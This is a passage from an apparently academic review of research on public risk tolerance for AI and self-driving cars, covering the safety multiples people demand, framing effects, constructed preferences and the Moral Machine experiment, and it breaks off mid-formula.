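The kind of task also matters. Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). The studies covered 93 kinds of decision and more than 82,000 reactions, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not require attention to a person's particular circumstances. Independent coders rated each kind of decision on these two qualities. The table shows the average preference for AI in standard deviations, from one version of the analysis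 in the paper's supplement, which split the decisions at the median rating. Negative numbers mean that people preferred a human.

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Even in the most favourable group, the preference for AI is small, and results vary widely within each group. The researchers estimated that 80 percent of new studies in that most favourable group would find an effect between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would find aversion to AI. People can also disagree about which group a task belongs in. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who regards sorting résumés as impersonal, while the applicants regard it as very personal. A company and its customers could disagree similarly about an agent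 that handles refund requests.

### How much safer a self-driving car must be

Self-driving cars allow a more exact comparison because researchers can state the risk of death for both kinds of driver. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, report that survey respondents in China and South Korea required self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The researchers calculated this figure from answers to other questions, and no respondent stated it directly.

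Each participant considered either human-driven or self-driving traffic. They read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with frequencies from one in a thousand to one in ten million, and rated each one "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve showing how acceptance fell as deaths became more frequent. The researchers then found the death rates at which the same share of people accepted each kind of traffic, and divided one rate by the other.

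Half of the Korean participants, for example, accepted about 10 deaths per million people a year from human drivers but only 2.2 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5. Averaged over acceptance levels from 30 to 80 percent, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in Korea and 4.7 in China. The ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China) and property damage (3.5 in both). The Chinese answers came from an earlier survey of 499 people, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019).

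The method makes the multiple sensitive to small differences in the answers. Suppose that each tenfold rise in the death rate lowers acceptance by b percentage points, and that at any given death rate, acceptance is g points lower for self-driving cars. The required safety multiple is then

10^(g/b)

If b is 20, a gap of 13 points gives a multiple of about 4.5, a gap of 8 points gives 2.5, and a gap of 20 points gives 10. The finding that people want self-driving cars to be safer is therefore much firmer than the figure of four to five.

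The absolute numbers are even harder to take literally. South Korea's actual traffic death rate was about eight times what half of the Korean participants would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times what half of the Chinese participants would. Enforcing these answers would mean banning ordinary driving. The ratio is more credible because confusion about very small numbers should affect the answers about both kinds of car.

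Liu and colleagues checked their result with simpler questions about a single taxi ride. When a self-driving taxi was as safe as the average human driver, Korean students rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.01 out of 10, compared with 4.57 for a human-driven taxi. Their willingness to ride was 4.64, compared with 6.12. Another group read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. Their answers to both questions did not differ significantly from those about the human driver, but they still felt more fear and dread. The check supports the general finding but not the exact multiple, because the researchers did not test a taxi that was two or three times as safe.

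Fear also did not explain why people found the self-driving taxi's risk less acceptable, but lower trust did, both in Korea and in a similar experiment with Chinese students. The trust question was about the vehicle's driving performance, so some participants may not have believed that the self-driving car was as safe as described. They would then be applying the same standard to human and machine drivers while disagreeing with the stated facts.

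### Drivers who think they are better than average

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) investigated whether people's opinion of their own driving helps explain why they demand so much safety from self-driving cars. They asked 1,745 Americans what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 percent. Participants also gave the minimum safety they would require to use a service such as Uber or Lyft, half of them for a human driver and half for a self-driving car. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. The more highly people rated their own driving, the more safety they demanded.

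The refusal makes sense given what a typical participant believes about her own driving. If the average driver's accident rate is 100, she believes hers is 34. A self-driving car that is 50 percent safer than average has a rate of 50, so she would expect switching to it to raise her risk by almost half. By this reasoning, she should accept only a car that is at least 66 percent safer than average, or about three times as safe. But if she is an average driver, refusing the first car leaves her with twice the risk she would face in it.

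Not everyone who reasons this way is mistaken. Although at most half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, a large majority can be safer than the mean if a few reckless people cause many of the accidents. Suppose that nine drivers each have 0.5 accidents per decade and the tenth driver has 5.5, so that the mean is one. A car that has 0.9 accidents per decade would raise the risk for each of the nine safer drivers, yet it would cut total accidents by 10 percent if all ten used it. The gain depends on the reckless driver switching, and he may be no more willing to do so than the others.

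In a second survey, Shariff and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking participants to rank themselves among all US drivers. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers, so many people must have overrated themselves. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites related evidence that people want less automation for themselves than for others because they think highly of their own driving.

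In a third study with 1,925 participants, Shariff and colleagues found that, on average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 percent. A passenger drives neither a self-driving taxi nor a human-driven one, so overconfidence in one's own driving cannot fully explain the higher standard for the machine.

That study also tested whether correcting people's view of their own driving would change their safety demands. The researchers told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves, including as drivers. Those participants' average rating of their own safety fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably. High self-ratings and high demands may therefore go together for some other reason, such as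 a habit of choosing high numbers on any scale.

A low opinion of other drivers does little to improve people's opinion of self-driving cars. Rafe and Das analysed a 2024 national US survey and found that worry about dangerous local driving was linked to slightly better ratings of AI's driving relative to humans'. But it was also linked to less enthusiasm for AI in general, which lowered those ratings, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

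### Mistakes that a person would not make

People can rate two machines differently even when both make the same number of mistakes. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people sequences of ten images of railway tracks. Red highlights marked everyone that an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had added them by hand to control the errors. In some sequences the system detected everyone. In others it made a plausible mistake, such as missing someone who was partly hidden, or an implausible one, such as missing someone in plain sight. The scenes were similar across conditions.

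On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the perfect system 95, the system with plausible misses 66 and the one with implausible misses 54. The gap between plausible and implausible misses remained when the errors affected the same number of images. For example, a system that missed someone in three of the ten images scored 66 if the misses were plausible and 45 if they were not. When it missed someone in all ten, the scores were 61 and 54.

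Participants seem to have treated an implausible error as evidence about what else the system might get wrong. Overlooking a half-hidden figure in poor light is a familiar human limitation that a supervisor can allow for by watching more closely in bad weather, but a system that overlooks a person standing in full view may fail anywhere. Likewise, an AI agent may lose less trust by deleting the wrong one of two similarly named files than by deleting a folder unrelated to its task, even if the two errors are equally easy to repair.

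The location of the missed person mattered even more. Plausible misses scored 82 when the person was far away and clear of the tracks, and 36 when the person was on the tracks close to the train. Müller had told participants that the system could only detect people and could not judge danger, but they still rated it lower for misses where the consequences would be worst. That is a reasonable way to judge the train as a whole, though unfair to the detector. The experiment had no human lookout for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would judge a person as harshly for the same mistakes.

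### When people blame the machine less

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, asked people about scenarios in which a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had, they blamed the machine less than the human.

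Research by Michael Laakasuo, discussed in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey an order out of respect for a patient's autonomy. The Institute treats the result cautiously because it conflicts with people's general aversion to machines making moral decisions.

These results are compatible with a strict safety standard, because blame and trust are different judgements. A person may refuse to ride in a car with faulty brakes without blaming the brakes. The car result also suggests that if a user approves an AI agent's mistaken payment, onlookers may direct most of their anger at the user and put too little pressure on the developer to fix the agent.

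### Bias or reasonable caution

A stricter standard for machines could be reasonable because their safety record is harder to establish. US drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. If a fleet of self-driving cars covers n miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident only that its true death rate is below about 3/n per mile. The fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and 1.5 billion to show that it is five times as safe. Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?* reports that the engineer Philip Koopman would require self-driving cars to be perhaps ten times safer than the average human, because simulations leave out situations their designers did not think of.

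On this view, the multiple is a margin for error. If a developer's estimate could be wrong by a factor of four, someone who wants a car at least as safe as a human driver should ask for an estimate four times better. The participants in the study by Liu and colleagues may have made a similar allowance when they trusted the self-driving taxi less than the stated figures justified. Most of them had never ridden in a self-driving car, and people who have used today's robotaxi services may need a smaller margin.

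Correlated failures give regulators a separate reason to be strict. If each of 10,000 human drivers has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious crash on any day, there will be about one crash a day. A fleet of 10,000 identical cars could have the same average if a shared fault made all of them crash together on one day in 27 years. The second pattern would overwhelm hospitals and has the catastrophic potential that people dread. But a passenger's own chance of crashing on a given day is the same in both cases, so correlation does not justify her stricter standard for a single ride. It is, however, a reason to lose confidence faster after a crash, because the crash signals further danger in Slovic's sense.

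Unclear liability affects the passenger more directly. *The effects of risk preferences on consumers’ reference-dependent choices for autonomous vehicles* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) estimated from hypothetical purchases that buyers would pay 28,880 yuan more for a self-driving car if they were not liable for its crashes. A passenger who has to pay for the car's mistakes has good reason to want it to make fewer than a taxi driver does, because the taxi driver is responsible for his own mistakes. Making the manufacturer liable might therefore reduce the demand for extra safety even if the car itself did not improve.

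Some of the extra strictness is harder to defend. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment on *betrayal aversion*, a strong dislike of harm from something that is supposed to protect people. Participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2 percent of the time to one that failed 1 percent of the time but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. They accepted a hundred extra failures for every injury they avoided, which makes sense only if the injury is at least a hundred times as bad as a failure to protect. A similar preference about cars could keep people in human-driven cars even when self-driving cars are safer. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over 30 years.

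Researchers could test these explanations on AI agents by keeping an agent's error rate fixed and varying the evidence for that rate, who pays for mistakes, and whether all copies of the agent fail together. People who doubt the evidence would probably relax their standard when an independent auditor confirms the error rate, and people worried about liability would probably relax it when the developer agrees to cover losses. Neither change is likely to have much effect on people who think a machine should not make the decision at all.

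## Experiments that change how a risk is described

Researchers can also keep the machine and its error rate the same and change only how they are described. If people's judgements change as a result, this is called a *framing effect*. Framing effects matter to a regulator who wants to know what failure rate the public will accept, because the answer may depend on whether the question mentions failures or successes.

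### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the best-known example, a questionnaire given to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent chose the certain programme. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain programme.

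Both groups had the same options, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently after reading the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. The questionnaire called the figures exact scientific estimates, so participants are unlikely to have read them as minimums. Any who did could sensibly have liked a programme that saves at least 200 people and disliked one under which at least 400 die.

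Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with their prospect theory. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a *reference point*, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. For example, winning $20 instead of $10 feels like a bigger improvement than winning $120 instead of $110. Describing the programmes by lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor counts as a gain, while describing them by deaths sets it at zero, so every death counts as a loss.

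For a gamble that yields x with probability p, yields y with probability q and otherwise changes nothing, the value is

π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

where v is the value of a gain or loss and π converts a probability into a decision weight. To see the reversal, let the value be the square root of the number of lives and leave the probabilities as they are. Saving 200 people for certain is worth about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the certain programme wins. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so now the gamble wins.

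Prospect theory also includes *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Loss aversion explains why people turn down fair bets on a coin toss. It does not change the prediction for the disease problem, because doubling both of the negative values above still leaves the gamble ahead. In the flight booking, however, counting losses double lowers the value of buying at once from 5 to 0.5, which is less than the 2 from asking first. A loss-averse user therefore wants the agent to ask, as does a user with Buchak's cautious risk function.

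The third part of the theory is its decision weights. People give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little, so cutting a risk from 1 percent to zero is worth more to them than cutting it from 2 percent to 1 percent. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein on a vaccine that cut the chance of a disease from 20 percent to 10 percent. People found the vaccine more attractive when the researchers described it as fully effective against one of two equally common strains than when they described it as effective in half of all cases. By the same logic, a developer could probably win more approval for a safeguard on an AI agent by saying that it eliminates mistaken payments than by saying that it halves costly mistakes, even if mistaken payments are exactly half of those mistakes.

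### Three ways to describe one agent

Suppose an agent fails in one of every 1,000 tasks and its user gives it 50 tasks a day. Two accurate descriptions of this risk are that the agent completes 99.9 percent of its tasks without failure and that it fails once every 20 days on average. The second depends on how much the agent is used. A user who gives it five tasks a day will see a failure every 200 days on average, while a company with a million users who each give it 50 tasks a day will see an average of 50,000 failures a day. An experiment on wording would have to mention the 50 daily tasks in every version, or the 20-day version would contain an extra fact.

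*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer) describes two earlier experiments in which people followed an AI system's advice more often when they read how often it was right than when they read how often it was wrong. One compared an 80 percent accuracy rate with a 20 percent error rate, and the other compared "correct in 8 out of 10 cases" with "incorrect in 2 out of 10". In the experiment with percentages, people followed the advice most often when they received no accuracy figure, perhaps because any figure below 100 percent reminds people that the system makes mistakes.

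Hunsicker and colleagues asked 468 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, to choose an AI system for use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. The most accurate system was right 95 percent of the time but gave no insight into its reasoning, the most transparent was right 75 percent of the time, and a third system fell in between. Half of the participants read accuracy rates and half read error rates. On five-point scales, those who read accuracy rates rated the system they had chosen 0.17 points higher for competence and 0.18 points higher for trust than those who read error rates did. Each difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

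The wording had no detectable effect on which system people chose. The odds of preferring accuracy to transparency were 0.81 times as high with accuracy rates as with error rates, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 1.14, so a moderate effect remains possible. The odds of preferring accuracy were nearly twice as high in medicine as in hiring, so the setting mattered more than the wording. Participants also saw three systems side by side, which may have helped them look past the wording in a way that people who read about only one agent cannot.

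These experiments do not show how people would react to "one failure every 20 days". Hunsicker and colleagues gave every participant both a percentage and a count out of 100, so their results cannot show whether those two formats affect people differently. Prospect theory makes no clear prediction about the 20-day version either. It predicts that people will overweight a chance as small as 0.1 percent per task, but underweight the chance of at least one failure over a 30-day month, which is about 78 percent. The 20-day version may still be more alarming because it makes a failure easier to picture.

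Wording could matter more as agents become more reliable. An improvement from 99.9 to 99.99 percent looks trivial as a success rate, but it means a tenfold drop in failures. Favorable descriptions may give an agent's reputation only limited protection. Manne (2025), in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI*, reports that people forgave an AI's small mistakes more readily after reading that it was competent, but a major mistake destroyed their trust regardless of the description.

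### Calling a system autonomous

Autonomy distinguishes agents from other AI systems, so it would be useful to know whether merely mentioning it makes people more worried. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information.

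The experiment on autonomy alone had 254 participants. Half read that Corion could not turn itself on or act independently. The other half read that it could do both, and that after a cool breeze it had switched itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The second group rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 in the first group. Their agreement that AI is harmful was also higher, by about half a point on a seven-point scale (0.28 standard deviations), but support for bans on advanced AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

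Two larger experiments varied both autonomy and sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Autonomy again raised perceived harm, by about 0.24 standard deviations among 741 people and 0.11 among 1,451, and again had no effect on support for bans. Sentience raised both perceived harm and support for bans when the researchers varied it alone, but neither in these two experiments. The average effect of autonomy across the pooled results was 0.72 standard deviations, but this figure includes opinions about whether Corion has a mind, which changed far more than opinions about harm.

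These are not framing effects in the strict sense, because an assistant that changes its own goals really is different from one that cannot. Such an assistant is also more independent than most commercial agents, which choose their own steps toward a goal the user has set. The questions about harm and bans concerned AI in general, so a participant might think Corion is no reason to ban advanced AI and still refuse to let Corion book a flight.

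Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025), in *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, came closer to changing only the description. They asked 592 people to use AI advice on electricity tariffs whose prices vary over time. They described the system's autonomy and ability to learn either positively or negatively, while keeping the facts the same. Describing its ability to learn positively increased trust, but describing its autonomy positively made people rely on it less. Praising a system's independence may remind users that they are giving up control, so companies that advertise it could make customers more cautious.

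### Names and metaphors

The term used for a system can affect people's opinions of it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) compared ten terms that researchers had used for systems that make or support decisions, including "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". One study, with 397 people, changed only the term and asked about qualities such as complexity and controllability. Another, with 622 people, put different terms into the stories from a well-known experiment on automated management decisions and asked about fairness and trust. The choice of term changed how people saw the systems' properties, such as complexity, and how they evaluated the systems, including how much they trusted them.

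Some of the disagreement between experiments on algorithm aversion may therefore come from differences in what the system is called. Dietvorst and colleagues told their forecasters about a "sophisticated statistical model", which is one of the ten terms, while other researchers have described similar systems as computers or algorithms.

People may also act differently when the source of advice is given a different name. In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) gave 568 people advice on either stock prices or romantic attraction and varied the name of its source. They measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of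 0.25. On both tasks, people gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than to advice from a "chatbot".

Describing AI in human terms has less consistent effects. Inie et al. (2024) found that such descriptions did not matter much for trust by themselves, and that their effect depended on the product and the kind of human quality they suggested.

The effects of metaphors are harder to study because people already have their own metaphors for AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They sorted the answers into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, explained 21 percent of the variation in trust and 18 percent of the variation in willingness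 to adopt AI. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, but they may have made that comparison because they already distrusted it.

Experiments on other topics suggest that a metaphor can also change opinions. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which people who read about crime described as a virus infecting a city favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it described as a beast preying on the city. Researchers could run a similar experiment on agents by describing the same system to some people as an intern and to others as an autopilot, then asking each group how much they would let it spend without approval.

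### The comparison in the question

A question can also move the reference point by offering a comparison. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 tasks and a human assistant makes two. The agent makes one fewer mistake than the assistant and one more than a perfect system would. The two differences are equal in size, but loss aversion predicts that the shortfall will bother people more than the improvement pleases them. A survey that compares the agent with the human assistant should therefore find more tolerance for it than one that compares it with a perfect system.

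Rafe and Das point out that research on self-driving cars usually asks whether people like or would use the technology, without asking how it compares with human drivers. Respondents therefore have to come up with their own comparison, and they don't all choose the same one. In one study that Rafe and Das cite, pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists may think first of the drivers who endanger them, while drivers may think of their own driving, which most of them rate highly.

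Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, conclude that people's assumptions about a self-driving car's abilities shape how they judge it after an accident. Two people who assume different abilities can therefore read the same crash report and hold the car to different standards.

Experimenters can change how people compare humans and algorithms without giving any information about performance. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people that varied whether humans or algorithms were described as usually making a decision. Participants judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than a person's when humans usually made the decision, but this difference was much smaller when algorithms usually made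 it. If this holds for AI agents, the public may tolerate their mistakes more as they become common, even if their error rates stay the same.

No comparison is neutral. Human performance is a natural benchmark for an agent that takes over a person's work, but it is a low standard where people perform badly. An Australian survey of acceptable AI risk used commercial aviation as a comparison, which sets a very high standard. Researchers can at least state which comparison they use and vary it across respondents.

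### Whether people have an answer before the question

Fischhoff and Slovic, despite their own work with rating scales, came to doubt that people always have settled preferences. Their doubt challenges one interpretation of framing effects, in which bad wording distorts those preferences and better questions would reveal them.

In *Value Elicitation* (1991), Fischhoff described a range of possibilities. At one extreme, people have a ready answer to any clear question about their values. At the other, they have only a few basic values, such as avoiding harm and being fair, and must work out what these imply in each case they are asked about. He expected ready answers on familiar, simple matters that are important in people's own lives, where they have had time to think and learn from experience. The price of coffee meets these conditions, but the acceptable failure rate of an agent that pays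 invoices does not, at least for someone who has never used one.

Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference while answering a question, and that the way the question is asked partly shapes it. His main evidence was *preference reversal*. Many people who choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize still put a higher price on the second bet. People give more weight to the amount of money when setting a price, and to the chance of winning when choosing. Neither method obviously reveals the real preference. People might similarly choose a slow, reliable agent over a fast, error-prone one but offer to pay more for the fast one.

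If Slovic is right about AI agents, a survey of risk tolerance creates part of the opinion it measures. Meier and Song's experiment on tornadoes and lead contamination fits this account, since people rated the same hazard as riskier when they were asked the general question first. The problem extends to moral dilemmas, where a researcher can describe the same choice as saving some people or letting others die.

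The evidence that people construct their preferences when asked is strongest where the question is unfamiliar or hides something important. In another problem from Tversky and Kahneman, 73 percent of 150 people chose a pair of gambles that was strictly worse than another pair, because they considered each gamble separately. When a new group of 86 saw the combined outcomes, all of them chose the better pair. That pair left them $10 better off, and they did not need to construct a preference for more money. An unwise choice under one wording therefore does not prove that people have no settled preference, since they may have missed what the options added up to.

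Some judgements about AI also stay the same when the wording changes. Participants in the study by Hunsicker and colleagues favoured accuracy more strongly in medicine than elsewhere, and the accuracy or error label made no clear difference to their choice. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, found that people performed better on a simple decision task when they believed an AI was helping them, although no AI was present. Describing the AI negatively did not remove the benefit. Their optimism was stable but mistaken, so a stable judgement is not necessarily well informed.

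Both sides could be right, one about rankings and the other about numbers. People may reliably rank an agent that prescribes drugs as riskier than one that drafts letters, and still have no fixed idea of how many failures to accept from either. Rankings can help a regulator decide which agents need the strictest limits. But the limit itself is a number, and constructed preferences should make people's numerical answers less reliable than their rankings.

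### Separating opinion from wording

A study that uses one wording cannot distinguish a settled opinion from one that the question helped to create. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested several wordings. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling from sets of four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

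The test mainly compares different dangers, so it provides little evidence about framing in the strict sense. But the low average for mental health came largely from a single message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, mental health scored in the middle. If the researchers had written only that message on the theme, they might have concluded that Americans cared little about AI and mental health.

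Researchers also need to ask the same people more than once. For example, participants could state the highest failure rate they would accept from an agent that books flights. Two weeks later, half would answer the same question again and half would answer an equivalent one in different words. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8 when the wording stays the same and at 0.75 when it changes, people probably have fairly settled views. If the correlations are 0.8 and 0.3, much of the answer comes from the wording. If both are 0.3, people have no stable answer under any wording, or they did not understand the question. The two-week gap makes people less likely to remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent.

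A large framing effect may not show up in correlations. If everyone accepts ten times as many failures when the question mentions successes, the two answers still correlate perfectly, because people stay in the same order. The researchers therefore also have to compare the typical answer under each wording and publish the whole range.

The median acceptable failure rate might be one in 2,000 tasks under one wording and one in 300 under another. Under either wording, the typical respondent would then accept an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks and reject one that fails once in 50. But the wording would determine whether they accept an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, so a regulator would need some other reason to allow or forbid it.

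## The Moral Machine and other crowdsourced moral choices

Researchers have also asked the public whom a machine should harm when it cannot avoid harming somebody. Most of these studies concern self-driving cars and draw on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a self-driving car, software replaces the bystander, so somebody has to decide in advance what it will do.

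In 2015 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked 1,928 Americans about such cases in six online surveys. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their article, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), with notes. In one survey, 76 percent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

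Far fewer people wanted to own such a car. In one survey, participants imagined riding with someone else and rated how likely they were to buy the car, out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to save more people.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a *social dilemma*, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by leaving it to others. Each person is safest when every other car minimises deaths and their own car protects them. Governments often solve such problems by law, for example by requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren. But average support for a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to minimise deaths stayed below the midpoint of the scale, and the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21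 with it.

The law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose self-driving cars would cut a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 200, and forcing them to minimise deaths in these rare dilemmas would save another five a year. If the law delayed the cars by one year, 800 more people would die, and the law would take 160 years to save that many. However, participants were stating intentions about cars they could not yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that these attitudes may change.

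Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, deny that people's morals conflict with what they would buy. Most people think a parent may refuse to divert a trolley onto their own children, even to save a larger number of strangers. If morality lets people favour their families, buying a protective car is not a moral failing. The 2015 surveys partly tested this. Participants gave the sacrifice less moral approval when they imagined a family member in the car, but their average rating was still about 60 out of 100. They therefore seem to have felt some conflict, though a rating so close to the middle could also mean they thought either choice was permissible.

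### How the Moral Machine works

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then helped to build the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and collected far more choices than any survey could. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes its design and results. Visitors see pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy riding in the car. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

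The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six are the potential victims' species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Visitors answer 13 dilemmas per session, two about each of the six victim attributes and one that is entirely random. Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a doctor, a homeless person, a pregnant woman and a dog. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas.

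To estimate how much an attribute matters, the researchers compare how often visitors spare each kind of character. For age, the calculation is

effect of age = P(younger characters spared) − P(older characters spared)

averaged over all the other attributes. The website sets details such as who is crossing legally at random, so young characters are no more likely than old ones to be obeying the law, and lawfulness cannot explain why visitors spare them more often. The effect of age was 0.49. In a dilemma between a younger and an older group, the two probabilities add up to one, so visitors spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time.

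This figure does not show how many people want cars to favour the young. It would be the same if three quarters of visitors always spared the young, or if every visitor spared them three times out of four and let the other details decide when. A rule favouring the young could face strong opposition from a quarter of visitors in the first case and from nobody in the second.

### What people chose and who they were

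By the end of 2017, about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories had made nearly 40 million decisions on the Moral Machine. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets (an effect of 0.58), larger groups over smaller ones (0.51) and the young over the old. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the weaker ones: sparing people who crossed legally (0.35), people of higher status (0.35), the fit (0.16), women (0.12) and pedestrians rather than passengers (0.10), and letting the car stay on course (0.06).

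The slight preference for pedestrians over passengers fits the earlier surveys. Visitors to the website judge what "the self-driving car" should do, so they answer as onlookers. The earlier surveys found people much less willing to sacrifice the passengers when asked which car they would buy for their families, a question the website does not include.

Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They used a statistical method to group countries with similar profiles across the nine effects, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America along with France and some places it has influenced. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger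 in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were more inclined to spare pedestrians who obeyed the law.

Visitors chose to come to the Moral Machine website, so they do not represent their countries. Only 27 percent of those who gave personal details were women, and most users were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The large number of decisions makes random error very small (the standard error for the effect of age is 0.0008), but adding more visitors of the same kind would not make the sample representative. Countries with more visitors also have more influence on the worldwide results. One country in the cluster analysis had 448,125 respondents, while another had 101.

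As a check, the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups of Americans so that the sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and education. The order of the effects stayed the same except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics had little influence on the order, but the reweighting does not correct for other differences, such as an interest in driverless cars.

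### From votes to a decision rule

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the website's data to build a rule that a car could apply to dilemmas nobody had voted on. They had 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million visitors, an average of about 14 each. Three members of their team, including Awad and Rahwan, also worked on the Moral Machine.

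Their method starts by building a model of each voter. It describes every outcome by features, such as the number of deaths and the victims' ages, and gives each voter a weight for each feature. An outcome's score for a voter is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. The chance that the voter prefers outcome a to outcome b is

P(a over b) = Φ(score of a − score of b)

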